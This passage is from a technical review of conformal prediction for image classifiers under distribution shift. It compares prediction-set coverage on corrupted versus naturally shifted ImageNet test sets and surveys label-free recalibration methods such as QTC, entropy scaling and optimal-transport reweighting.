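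Temperature also explains a discrepancy between papers. With ResNet-152, APS sets averaged 10.4 labels in the original RAPS paper but 6.37 in Kasa and Taylor. The RAPS paper adjusted the temperature first, and its figure is close to the 11.1 that Dabah and Tirer obtained after doing the same. Kasa and Taylor probably did not adjust the temperature, since their result almost matches the unadjusted figure of 6.34.

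Training also changes the tail. Xi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using two common techniques, label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct label slightly below 100% and shares the rest among the other labels. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. Each technique raised accuracy by about a point, but the average APS set grew from 4.91 labels to 11.9 with label smoothing and 12.5 with mixup.

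Something similar may have happened with DeiT-S, but Kasa and Taylor didn't test this explanation, and they don't describe the DeiT training in enough detail to check it. The explanation can't be complete, because DeiT-B is from the same family and its APS sets average 11.6 labels. With a long, flat tail, though, a small difference in the threshold could explain much of the rest.

Architecture explains differences in set size poorly. Three studies measured APS on ordinary ImageNet with a ViT-B trained on labelled images. The average set had 4.6 labels in Kasa and Taylor, 14.6 in Xi and colleagues and 38.8 in Fillioux and colleagues. Accuracy accounts for some of this difference, since the network was right on 84.6% of images in Kasa and Taylor and 76.1% in Fillioux and colleagues. But Fillioux and colleagues also tested three slightly less accurate transformers, trained by self-supervision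 or on pairs of images and text, whose sets averaged only 9.4 to 10.0 labels.

The long tail also affects how to interpret the results under shift. On ImageNet-V2, APS covers 90.1% with DeiT-S and 87.2% with ViT-S, but DeiT-S needs 125 more labels per image to reach the higher coverage. Lowering the temperature would remove most of those labels on ordinary images. It is unknown whether this would also remove the coverage that APS keeps under shift, because all three temperature studies calibrated and tested on the same kind of image. If the tendency Yilmaz and Heckel reported holds here too, at least some of that coverage would be lost.

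## Why corruptions and natural shifts reduce coverage differently

A corruption at severity 5 usually lowers a network's accuracy far more than a re-collected set of photographs does. The corruption would therefore reduce coverage more even if corruptions and natural shifts affected prediction sets in the same way. A fairer comparison uses a corruption and a natural shift on which the same network is about equally accurate.

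### Shifts at the same accuracy

Kasa and Taylor's 2023 results allow this comparison for four of their six networks. The table pairs each natural shift with the corruption closest to it in accuracy, if the two are within two points. The other two networks, both ViTs, have no pair that close. Each corruption figure is an average over the five severities, and all figures except set size are percentages.

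| Network | Shift | Accuracy | THR coverage | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | ImageNet-V2 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 87.7 | 18 |
| | Contrast | 72.9 | 76.5 | 98.4 | 216 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-V2 | 70.7 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 133 |
| | Contrast | 69.1 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 144 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 80.9 | 86.3 | 16 |
| | Brightness | 65.0 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 28 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-V2 | 67.0 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 12 |
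| | Brightness | 68.9 | 84.2 | 90.4 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 27 |
| | Motion blur | 36.2 | 52.8 | 86.4 | 118 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-R | 41.3 | 53.4 | 72.3 | 23 |
| | Gaussian noise | 42.1 | 57.3 | 83.9 | 85 |

With THR, the kind of shift makes little consistent difference to coverage, which differs by at most five points within a pair. Coverage is higher on the corruption in four pairs and on the natural shift in two. In all six, it is higher on the shift with slightly higher accuracy.

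With APS, coverage is 3 to 15 percentage points higher on the corruption than on the natural shift in all six pairs, and the sets are also larger. The effect is clearest on images that the network misclassifies. DeiT-B's top answer is correct on 72.9% of the contrast images, but its APS sets cover 98.4%, so they must include the true label for at least 94% of the images it misclassifies. The same calculation gives a minimum of 54% for ImageNet-V2.

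With RAPS, DeiT-B's coverage is 89.2% on the contrast corruption and 83.8% on ImageNet-V2, but DeiT-S's coverage is almost the same on both (84.2% and 84.0%).

Averaging over severities could distort these comparisons, because a mixture of mild and harsh corruption may behave differently from one shift with the same average accuracy. But averaging can't fully explain the three largest APS differences. DeiT-B's coverage for contrast averages 98.4% over the five severities, so even if coverage were 100% at four of them, it would be 92% at the fifth, still above the 87.7% for ImageNet-V2.

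For ResNet-50 on motion blur, the APS coverage percentages at the five severities add up to 432. Even if the two mildest severities had full coverage, the other three would average 77%, compared with 71% on ImageNet-R. THR averages only 37% on those three severities, well below its 50% on ImageNet-R. So APS has higher coverage on the heavily blurred images than on ImageNet-R, even though THR has lower coverage on them. The same argument holds for ResNet-152 with Gaussian noise, but only by a small margin (73.2% against 72.3%).

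The smaller differences are less certain. Both ResNets are almost two points more accurate on the brightness corruption than on ImageNet-V2, which probably accounts for some of their four-point advantage in APS coverage. When Kasa and others measured ResNet-50 again in 2024, some corruption results changed by several points.

Set sizes on ImageNet-R may not be directly comparable with those from 1,000-label tests, because that test probably had only 200 possible labels. If so, the average ResNet-50 set contains 27 of 200 labels (13%) on ImageNet-R and 118 of 1,000 (12%) on the other shift, which is about the same share. The ImageNet-V2 pairs don't have this problem, since both sides use all 1,000 labels.

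### Flattened outputs and confident errors

A likely explanation is that the network makes different kinds of mistakes on corrupted images than on naturally shifted ones. Suppose the THR cutoff is 0.15, the APS threshold is 0.95, and the network misclassifies two images.

The softmax output for the first image is flattened. A wrong label ranks first with 0.20, the true label comes second with 0.10, and the other 998 labels share the remaining 0.70 equally. THR misses the true label because 0.10 is below the cutoff. APS includes it because the running total is only 0.30 after adding it, although the APS set ends up with more than 900 labels.

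The second image is a confident error, where the wrong label has probability 0.97, the true label has 0.01, and the rest share 0.02. THR again misses the true label. APS also misses it, because the running total is already 0.98 when it reaches the true label. Depending on the version of APS, the set contains only the wrong label or is empty.

Suppose a network is right on 70% of images and both THR and APS cover all of those. If every mistake is a confident error, both methods have 70% coverage. If every mistake instead comes from a flattened output like the first one, THR still has 70% coverage but APS has 100%. Two shifts with the same accuracy can therefore have the same THR coverage and very different APS coverage, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

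Flattening can also reduce THR coverage on images that the network classifies correctly, because it can leave the set empty. This may be why DeiT-B has lower THR coverage on contrast than on ImageNet-V2, even though its accuracy is nearly the same on both. Its THR sets are also smaller on contrast, with an average of 1.13 labels compared with 1.34 on ImageNet-V2.

The tables fit this account but do not prove it, because they contain averages over whole test sets and the account is about the softmax outputs of individual misclassified images. APS coverage could also differ because the network tends to rank the true label higher on misclassified corrupted images than on misclassified naturally shifted ones, regardless of its confidence.

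Empty THR sets would be more direct evidence of flattening, because when a model is confidently wrong, the wrong label passes the cutoff and the set isn't empty. Kasa and Taylor report only average set sizes, so the exact share of empty sets is unknown.

There is also evidence that synthetic shifts don't always flatten the outputs. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tests prediction sets on small images with altered appearance and added Gaussian noise. The sets were calibrated for 80% coverage with a score based on the margin, which is a label's raw output minus the highest raw output among the other labels. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, coverage fell to 30% and the average set had 0.83 labels.

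With this score, the top label's margin is always at least zero, so a set can be empty only if the threshold is positive. The average set size is below one, so some sets must be empty and the threshold must be positive. Only one label can have a positive margin, so no set contains more than one label. About 83% of the CIFAR-10 images must therefore have received a single label. Only 30% of the images received the correct label, and the other 53% received a wrong one whose margin was large enough to meet the calibrated threshold.

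On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the strongest shift had the opposite effect. Sets averaged 0.41 labels at 24% coverage, so about 59% were empty and only 17% held a single wrong label. The networks were small and the figures are averages over five runs, but they show that a synthetic shift can produce either kind of failure. Corruptions and natural shifts therefore differ, at best, in their tendency to produce flattened outputs or confident errors.

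### Entropy and the required threshold

Kasa and colleagues looked at the relationship between confidence and coverage more directly, as groundwork for a method that enlarges prediction sets when a network is uncertain. They measured uncertainty with the entropy of the softmax outputs,

h(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 6.9 for 1,000 labels, when they all have the same.

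Test sets with higher average entropy had lower average softmax outputs for the true label. Shifts also usually reduced the variance of the softmax outputs, which was taken in the paper as a sign that the network appears less uncertain by that measure. But if the variance is taken across labels, it is zero when all labels are equally probable, so a lower variance is another sign of flattening. Natural shifts therefore seem to flatten the outputs too, and coverage depends on whether they do so enough to reflect the extra mistakes.

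The two invented images show why entropy can be a poor guide to the threshold. The flattened output has an entropy of about 5.6, and the THR cutoff would have to fall from 0.15 to 0.10, a factor of 1.5, to include its true label. The confident error has an entropy of 0.3, but its cutoff would have to fall from 0.15 to 0.01, a factor of 15. A rule that lowers the cutoff as entropy rises would therefore lower it more for the flattened output, which needs the smaller correction.

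Kasa and colleagues calculated the correction that would restore the target coverage on whole test sets. This was the cutoff from ordinary ImageNet divided by the cutoff needed for the shifted images, which they could find only by using the labels. They varied the target coverage and plotted the correction against a high quantile of the entropy on logarithmic axes. The slope of a fitted line gives the power of entropy that the correction has to follow. When the entropy doubles, the correction doubles if the slope is 1 and quadruples if it is 2.

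On mild and moderate shifts, the slope was between 1 and 2. ImageNet-R required a higher power, so the required cutoff fell faster than expected from the rise in entropy. Confident errors would have this effect, because they lower the true label's output without adding much entropy.

Severity is another possible explanation, since Kasa and colleagues found that the slope generally increases as shifts get worse. Their simple entropy-based correction also failed on both ImageNet-R and contrast at severity 5, an extreme corruption. But ResNet-50's uncorrected THR coverage was 50% on ImageNet-R and 9% on the contrast images, so the two shifts differ greatly in severity. If only severity mattered, ImageNet-R should behave more like contrast at severity 3 or 4, where coverage was 66% and 36%. This suggests that the kind of shift also matters, but the evidence is modest because it comes from a small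 number of test sets.

### Adapting the network to new images

An experiment that changes the network gives stronger evidence that the two kinds of shift differ. Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on the new images without their labels. One such method, ETA, runs the network on a batch of images, skips those whose outputs resemble earlier ones, and gives more weight to images with low-entropy predictions. It then takes one training step to lower the entropy of the network's predictions.

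Kasa and colleagues tested ETA alone as a baseline, using THR with a threshold set on ordinary ImageNet and left unchanged. At contrast severity 5, ETA raised ResNet-50's coverage from 9% to 63%. The table covers all the ImageNet shifts they tabulated. The corruption rows are averages over the five severities, and the last column is the share of the gap to 90% coverage that ETA closed.

| Shift | Coverage without ETA | Coverage with ETA | Share of gap closed |
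|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet-A | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| ImageNet-R | 50% | 62% | 30% |
| Brightness | 84% | 87% | 39% |
| Gaussian noise | 46% | 73% | 62% |
| Motion blur | 56% | 78% | 66% |
| Contrast | 54% | 80% | 71% |

ResNet-50 had the same accuracy on ImageNet-R and motion blur in the earlier study, which makes the two especially useful to compare. ETA added about 12 points of coverage on ImageNet-R and 23 on motion blur. Coverage on ImageNet-R rose even though the sets shrank slightly, from 3.4 labels to 3.0.

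Other networks gained even less on natural shifts. ETA raised coverage on ImageNet-R by seven points for ResNet-152 but by only one point for each of the two ViTs. It did not change coverage on ImageNet-V2 for any of the four networks.

These results are consistent with corruptions flattening the model's outputs and natural shifts producing more confident errors. If the model still ranks the true label of a corrupted image first but gives it too little probability, lowering the entropy can raise that probability back above the THR cutoff. A confident error already has low entropy, so the same training step is unlikely to change the answer and may even reinforce it.

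But the results don't establish that mechanism. A corruption changes thousands of images in a similar way, so a few adjustments to the network might correct for all of them at once. The new photographs in ImageNet-V2 have no single common defect to correct. ETA may therefore have raised coverage by making the network more accurate on corrupted images, and the coverage tables don't show whether the gain came from better answers or sharper probabilities. They do show that unlabelled images are enough to recover much of the coverage lost to corruption, but almost none of the coverage lost on ImageNet-V2.

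The result for ImageNet-A is less certain. Kasa and colleagues reported that Tent, a simpler adaptation method that also minimises entropy, increased coverage from 7% to 21%. Coverage in the ETA test started at 3%, and it should have started there in the Tent test too if the network and threshold were the same, so something else may have differed between the two experiments.

### Thresholds learned from corruptions

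If confidence and coverage were related in the same way under every shift, a model could learn the relationship from corruptions and apply it to sketches. Yilmaz and Heckel tried this with 18 corruptions at five severities, which gave them 90 shifted versions of the ImageNet validation set. Because the labels are known, they could calculate the threshold that would give the desired coverage on each version. They trained a small four-layer neural network to predict this threshold from the classifier's softmax outputs alone.

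The predictor needs a short description of those outputs, and they compared several:

- the average confidence, meaning the average of the highest softmax output on each image
- the change in average confidence from ordinary ImageNet
- a histogram of the confidences, with or without its top bin
- the average confidence within each predicted class

The confidence histograms were included because a conformal threshold depends on more than average confidence. Two test sets can have the same average confidence while one has many more images on which the network gives the true label a very low output, and those images determine where a 90% threshold has to be. Histograms without the top bin were also tried, because networks tend to be overconfident, which concentrates most images in that bin.

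The histogram without its top bin was the best of these predictors on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but Yilmaz and Heckel describe its improvements as "inconsistent or insufficient" across the coverage targets they tried. The relationship the predictors learned from corruptions did not transfer reliably to natural shifts.

Too little training data could partly explain this failure. Ninety examples are few for a four-layer network, and they are not independent, because five severities of the same blur are closely related. The experiment also did not train on some corruptions and test on others, which would be an important control. If the predictors failed there too, the difference between synthetic and natural shifts would not explain the failure.

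The recalibration method that Yilmaz and Heckel propose also uses only confidences from unlabelled images, and it reduced the coverage gap much more than the learned predictors did. The results therefore don't imply that confidence is useless on natural shifts.

### Earlier findings on accuracy and confidence

Researchers studying accuracy had already found that results on corruptions transfer poorly to natural shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They aimed to separate robustness from general accuracy, since more accurate models usually do better on shifted images too.

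They therefore plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet for 78 standard models and fitted a curve, β. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above that curve:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

A standard model has an effective robustness of about zero even if its accuracy falls by ten points under the shift, because models with similar accuracy on the original test set lose about as much.

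Some training methods gave models high effective robustness to corruptions, but this only weakly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to fool the network, had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness on ImageNet-V2.

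A few corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the rest, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to re-collected photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and its benefit on ImageNet-V2 was small. ImageNet-R was a partial exception, since models trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of synthetically altering the training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there.

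In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues studied whether a network's confidence reflects its loss of accuracy. They cite a large 2019 comparison in which Ovadia and colleagues found that methods for making confidence match accuracy seldom work as intended under shift. They started with the simplest estimate of accuracy without labels, the network's average confidence. If a network is 70% confident on average, it is estimated to be right on 70% of the images.

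Across 12 kinds of network, they compared this estimate with the actual accuracy:

| Kind of shift | Average loss of accuracy | Average error of the estimate | Error as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions | 33 points | 7.6 points | 23% |
| Natural shifts | 23 points | 9.2 points | 40% |
| ImageNet-A | 87 points | 47.6 points | 55% |

Relative to the accuracy lost, confidence was considerably more misleading on natural shifts than on corruptions. The errors are absolute values, so they could include underconfident networks, but the researchers describe average confidence as too optimistic. This is the best evidence here that natural shifts produce more confident errors, although a network can be overconfident on average without assigning 97% confidence to any particular wrong label.

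The estimate's accuracy also varied among natural shifts. It was within five points on an easy version of ImageNet-V2 and furthest off on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain many images that are not photographs. The confident-error explanation should therefore apply more strongly to drawings and sketches than to re-collected photographs. The APS differences for the two ResNets are consistent with this, at 12 to 15 points for ImageNet-R and about 4 for ImageNet-V2.

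Guillory and colleagues also ran the control missing from the threshold experiment. They trained simple predictors of accuracy on some corruptions, then tested them on other corruptions and on natural shifts. One predictor used the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far the network's internal features have moved. Its average error on new corruptions was 3.9 points, about half that of average confidence, but on natural shifts it did worse than average confidence. This makes it less likely that Yilmaz and Heckel's predictors failed only because they had too few examples.

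However, the change in average confidence predicted accuracy fairly well, with an average error of 3.9 points on new corruptions and 5.0 on natural shifts. Natural shifts therefore lower confidence roughly in proportion to the loss of accuracy. This is enough to estimate accuracy decently but not to set a conformal threshold, which depends on how low the model's output for the true label falls on the hardest images.

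### Other possible explanations

Corruptions and natural shifts differ in more than the kind of mistake they cause. At least four other differences could affect the comparison.

Label noise is one reason corruptions and natural shifts reduce coverage differently. ImageNet-C reuses the original ImageNet photographs, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, so it has the same labelling mistakes. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, and people are unsure whether the recorded class is right for more of them. If a network confidently names another object in such a photograph, its answer counts as a confident error even though it may be reasonable.

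Label noise probably can't explain the whole difference. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so most of the new labels seem usable. For ImageNet-R, graduate students removed images that showed more than one class.

Selecting harder images could have a similar effect even if every label is correct. The matching procedure behind ImageNet-V2 favoured somewhat harder images, and ImageNet-A consists of images that particular networks misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. This change in trend at ResNet-50's accuracy suggests that much of the difficulty is specific to the network used to filter the images. Low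 coverage on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence about natural shifts in general.

The smaller label space affects only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so it can't explain the differences in the ImageNet-V2 pairs. Dropping 800 labels and rescaling the rest can push a true label's running total past the APS threshold, as the four-class example in an earlier section showed, which may explain some of the 12- to 15-point differences on ImageNet-R. APS also had low coverage on ImageNet-Sketch in Yilmaz and Heckel's tests, at 64%, even though all 1,000 labels were available. That is well below ResNet-50's average coverage on any of the four corruptions, but the comparison is rough because sketches are probably also harder for the network.

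The last candidate explanation is severity. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary split conformal prediction lost coverage on Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog. Methods designed to withstand a fixed amount of shift kept more coverage, but they also degraded as severity increased. Severity clearly has a large effect within one corruption. Comparing shifts at equal accuracy removes much of that effect, and the arithmetic on the five-severity averages shows that mixing severities cannot fully explain the three largest APS differences. It could still fully explain the differences for the brightness pairs and DeiT-S.

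Of these four alternative explanations, selection and label noise are the most serious for ImageNet-V2, and label space is the most serious for ImageNet-R. None of the four explains why adaptation works so much better on corruptions, but the defect that corrupted images share might.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of the data for a better test already exist. A researcher could take one network, calibrate THR and APS on half of the ordinary validation images, corrupt the other half, and save all 1,000 softmax outputs for every shifted image. The researcher would adjust the strength of each corruption until the network's accuracy matched its accuracy on the natural shift, instead of averaging over five severities.

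The main comparison would use only misclassified images, with measurements of the top label's probability, the true label's rank, and the cumulative probability at which APS reaches the true label. If confident errors explain the difference in coverage, natural shifts should have more misclassified images with a very high top probability. APS coverage should also be about the same for both kinds of shift among misclassified images with similar top probabilities. If coverage still differed, the next step would be to examine the true label's rank.

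Each rival explanation calls for one change to this comparison:

| Explanation | Change to the comparison | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Collect every valid label for the calibration, corrupted and natural images | The difference in APS coverage shrinks |
| Selection of hard images | Choose hard photographs from the ordinary validation set, using people's judgements or other networks' errors, until accuracy matches ImageNet-V2 | The hard photographs have the same low APS coverage as ImageNet-V2 |
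| Label space | Calibrate and test on the same 200 classes for both corrupted images and ImageNet-R | The difference on ImageNet-R shrinks |
| Severity | Use a single corruption strength matched for accuracy | The difference shrinks compared with the five-severity average |

Corrupting the natural test sets would also help. If blur flattens the outputs on ImageNet-V2 photographs as it does on ordinary ones, APS sets should grow, and some confident errors should become uncertain ones that APS can cover. Coverage might then rise even though accuracy falls.

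Measuring accuracy before and after adaptation could test the explanation for ETA's results. If accuracy on corrupted images rose as much as THR coverage did, ETA mainly corrected the network's answers. If coverage rose much more, the network had probably already been ranking the true label first but giving it too little probability.

Only the label-noise test would need many new annotations. The sample should also be large enough. DeiT-B misclassifies about 2,700 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images, which is enough to estimate the share of confident errors among them to within about two percentage points.

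## Attempts to restore coverage without new labels, 2022 to 2026

Recalibration needs labelled images from the new source, but several groups have tried to restore coverage using only unlabelled ones. No method can do this for every shift, so each makes an assumption about the unlabelled images or the shift itself.

Most of these methods keep the classifier unchanged and only choose a new threshold. Two methods that apply the same score and threshold to the same outputs produce identical sets. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted several methods to equal coverage on small-image datasets, those that shared a score had average set sizes within 0.04 labels of each other. So these methods differ mainly in how well they estimate the threshold. Getting smaller sets at equal coverage requires changing the score or the classifier.

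### Matching confidence quantiles

For most shifts there is some stricter error rate β that would solve the problem. A threshold that covers 1 − β of ordinary images would cover 90% of the new ones. Yilmaz and Heckel estimate β with a method called Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC), which uses only the highest softmax output on each image, its confidence. With α = 0.1, the steps are:

1. Find the confidence value that 10% of the new images fall below.
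2. Measure the share of ordinary images below that value. This is the first estimate of β.
3. Find the confidence value that 10% of ordinary images exceed, and measure the share of new images above it. This is the second estimate.
4. Take the smaller estimate and recalibrate on the labelled ordinary images with a target of 1 − β.

Suppose 10% of the new images have confidence below 0.25, but only 3% of ordinary images do, so the first estimate is 3%. Suppose also that 10% of ordinary images have confidence above 0.99, but only 4% of the new images do, so the second estimate is 4%. QTC then uses 3% and sets the new threshold so that the prediction sets cover 97% of ordinary images.

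The first estimate depends on images that the network classifies with low confidence, which can be scarce because networks tend to be overconfident. The second uses high-confidence images instead. Each estimate worked better in some of the experiments, so QTC computes both.

Without a shift, both estimates are 10% and the threshold does not change. If the network is more confident on the new images, both estimates can rise above 10%, and QTC tightens the threshold. That would be a mistake if the extra confidence were on images the network misclassifies.

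Yilmaz and Heckel tested QTC with the same two convolutional networks as before on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. They chart the results without giving exact numbers. With THR and a 90% target, QTC reduced the coverage gap far more than the predictors they had trained on corruptions, and in some cases closed it. It also reduced the gap substantially at other targets, with both THR and APS. The improvement is impressive on ImageNet-Sketch, where THR's coverage was 38% before QTC. But the ImageNet charts show only coverage, not how many labels QTC added to the prediction sets.

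Another experiment compared QTC with weighting, which gives more influence to calibration images that resemble the test images. The test images were infographics from DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. When the calibration data included all six styles, weighting closed the coverage gap and QTC only narrowed it. When only real photographs and infographics were available, QTC did slightly better than weighting. The second case is closer to ImageNet, where every calibration image is an ordinary photograph.

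### A model in which the match is exact

Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the first estimate is correct, given unlimited data, in a simple model with two classes. Each example has one feature that is always a reliable guide to the class and a second, spurious feature that agrees with the class on most ordinary examples but may agree less often after a shift. A logistic regression classifier that gives positive weight to both features makes mistakes only when the spurious feature disagrees with the class.

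Suppose the spurious feature disagrees on 20% of ordinary examples and 40% of new ones. If the permitted error rate of 10% is below the classifier's own error rate, the least confident 10% of new examples all belong to the disagreeing group and make up a quarter of it. The least confident quarter of the disagreeing group in the ordinary data is 5% of all ordinary examples, so QTC estimates β as 5%.

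The ideal threshold misses 10% of the new examples. The missed examples belong to the disagreeing group and make up a quarter of it, so the same threshold misses 5% of ordinary examples, and the estimate is exactly right.

The proof works because the shift changes only the size of the disagreeing group. Inside the group, the reliable feature has the same distribution as before, so low-confidence predictions and missed labels increase by the same factor. A change from photographs to sketches alters the images themselves, so the two need not increase together. The theorem shows that QTC can work, but it doesn't explain why QTC did well on ImageNet-Sketch.

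### Scaling by entropy

Kasa and colleagues proposed a simpler correction called entropy-scaled conformal prediction (ECP). It computes the entropy of the softmax outputs for each new image and takes the 90th percentile of these values, u. If u is above 1, ECP multiplies every softmax output by u before comparing it with the old THR cutoff. This is equivalent to dividing the cutoff by u, or by u² in the quadratic version. With a cutoff of 0.15 and u = 2, the linear version lowers the cutoff to 0.075 and the quadratic version lowers it to 0.0375.

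Unlike QTC, ECP never compares the new images with unshifted ones, so it can enlarge the sets even when there is no shift. An entropy of 1 is fairly common. If a model assigns an image a probability of 0.80 for one label and 0.02 for each of ten others, the entropy is 0.96, and ECP starts to enlarge the sets once slightly more than a tenth of the images are less certain than this.

A second method, EACP, first adapts the network with ETA, the entropy-lowering procedure from the previous section, and then applies the same scaling. Adaptation reduces u, which keeps the sets smaller, and it can also improve the network's predictions. The table shows ResNet-50's coverage, with average set size in brackets.

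| Test set | Uncorrected THR | ECP, linear | ECP, quadratic | EACP, linear | EACP, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 86% (4.2) | 91% (7.6) | 86% (4.5) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 61% (9.1) | 72% (23.3) | 71% (6.8) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 10% (7.4) | 27% (15.1) | 14% (8.7) | 30% (10.1) |

On ImageNet-R, changing the classifier can make prediction sets much smaller at nearly the same coverage. Quadratic ECP covers 72% with an average of 23.3 labels per set, while linear EACP, which adapts the classifier, covers 71% with 6.8. On ImageNet-V2, adaptation doesn't improve coverage and makes the sets slightly larger.

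Siahkali and colleagues reran ECP on ImageNet-R with a pretrained ResNet-50 and got almost the same results: 60.9% coverage with 9.2 labels per set for the linear version, and 72.2% with 23.1 for the quadratic one. The ImageNet-A figures are less dependable. A separate table from Kasa and colleagues gives 19.1 labels for quadratic EACP instead of 10.1. In their experiment with Tent, the simpler adaptation method, quadratic ECP covered 58% of ImageNet-A with 204 labels per set. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so that test must have allowed labels outside those 200.

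Switching from THR to APS is a useful comparison because it needs no correction. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, ResNet-50 with ordinary APS covered 71.0% of ImageNet-R with 26.6 labels per set on average, about the same as quadratic ECP. On ImageNet-V2, ECP was clearly better, covering 91% with 7.6 labels, while APS covered 86.3% with 15.8.

Better networks need fewer extra labels in their prediction sets. With ViT-B, quadratic EACP covered 90% of ImageNet-V2 with an average of 2.4 labels per set, 79% of ImageNet-R with 8.0 and 76% of ImageNet-A with 6.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from the scaling; for the two ViTs, adaptation added at most one percentage point of coverage to quadratic ECP on these test sets.

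### Coverage by corruption severity

The next table gives coverage in percent for ResNet-50 at each severity, using the quadratic versions.

| Corruption and method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrast** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected THR | 83 | 78 | 66 | 36 | 9 |
| ECP | 93 | 92 | 89 | 79 | 60 |
| EACP | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 87 |
| **Brightness** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected THR | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 78 |
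| ECP | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| EACP | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| **Gaussian noise** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected THR | 79 | 69 | 50 | 26 | 7 |
| ECP | 92 | 88 | 80 | 86 | 38 |
| EACP | 93 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 84 |
| **Motion blur** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected THR | 83 | 74 | 57 | 37 | 27 |
| ECP | 94 | 92 | 86 | 75 | 68 |
| EACP | 93 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 |

ECP alone restores coverage under mild corruption, but at severity 5 it does so only for brightness. EACP stays within six percentage points of the target for every corruption and severity. The ECP value of 86% for noise at severity 4 looks like a misprint, since the values at the adjacent severities are 80% and 38%.

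Kasa and colleagues measured 59% coverage for uncorrected THR on the stream of gradually changing corruptions. ECP raised coverage to 84% with 37 labels per set, and EACP raised it to 88% with 22. Kasa and colleagues compared both methods with five online methods that receive the true label after every prediction and use it to adjust the threshold. Four of these reached 90% coverage, but their sets averaged between 101 and 417 labels.

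However, those four methods were steadier than EACP. In the worst run of 128 images, their coverage was off target by 5 to 7 percentage points, while EACP's was off by 20 and the fifth online method's by 24. Someone who needs reliable coverage over short periods would still gain a lot from labels.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* instead gives the calibration scores unequal weights, to make their weighted distribution resemble that of the true labels' scores on the new images. The true labels' scores are unknown, but each must lie between the lowest and highest scores that the classifier gives to any label on that image.

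The lowest scores from all the new images form one distribution and the highest scores form another. Let F(s) be the share of true-label calibration scores at or below s, and let F_low(s) and F_high(s) be the same shares for the lowest and highest scores. If p(s) is the density of the calibration scores, then

total coverage gap ≤ ½ ∫ p(s) · [ |F(s) − F_high(s)| + |F(s) − F_low(s)| + F_low(s) − F_high(s) ] ds.

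The total coverage gap is the absolute change in coverage averaged over every target from 0% to 100%. The method adjusts the weights, which change F and p, to minimize the right-hand side.

If F already lies between the other two curves, the bound reduces to ∫ p(s) · [F_low(s) − F_high(s)] ds. It then measures the gap between those two curves, which can be large even without a shift. The paper therefore warns that reweighting may lower the quality of coverage when the shift is small or absent, and advises users to check for a shift first.

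A second version replaces the extremes with two random labels for each image, one drawn from the softmax distribution and the other uniformly from all labels. The first represents a classifier whose probabilities are correct, and the second represents one whose outputs carry no information about the label. The scores of these random labels don't always bracket those of the true labels, but they usually did in the experiments.

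These weights usually give the higher scores more influence, which loosens the threshold. They don't select photographs that resemble foggy ones. The new threshold is always one of the existing calibration scores, so a small calibration set leaves fewer possible thresholds.

The ImageNet-C test used ResNet-50 with THR, all 15 standard corruptions, 300 labelled ordinary images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. The table gives coverage, with average set size in brackets. The last column shows the results of recalibrating on labelled corrupted images.

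| Severity | Uncorrected | Lowest and highest scores | Random labels | Recalibrated with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 92.7% (17.8) | 94.8% (29.4) | 89.8% (10.7) |
| 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 89.4% (72.2) | 93.5% (123.3) | 89.9% (80.1) |
| 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 74.7% (151.4) | 84.0% (265.5) | 89.7% (338.6) |

Both versions recover a lot of coverage, but the severity 5 figures may be too high, because the figures in a more detailed table in the same paper average 71.3% and 79.5%. The weight adjustment ran for 1,000 steps at severity 1, 3,000 at severity 3 and 5,000 at severity 5. A user wouldn't know the severity and would have to estimate it before choosing the number of steps.

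Even with the correct threshold, 90% coverage at severity 5 takes 339 labels per image (last column), because the classifier can no longer tell the images apart.
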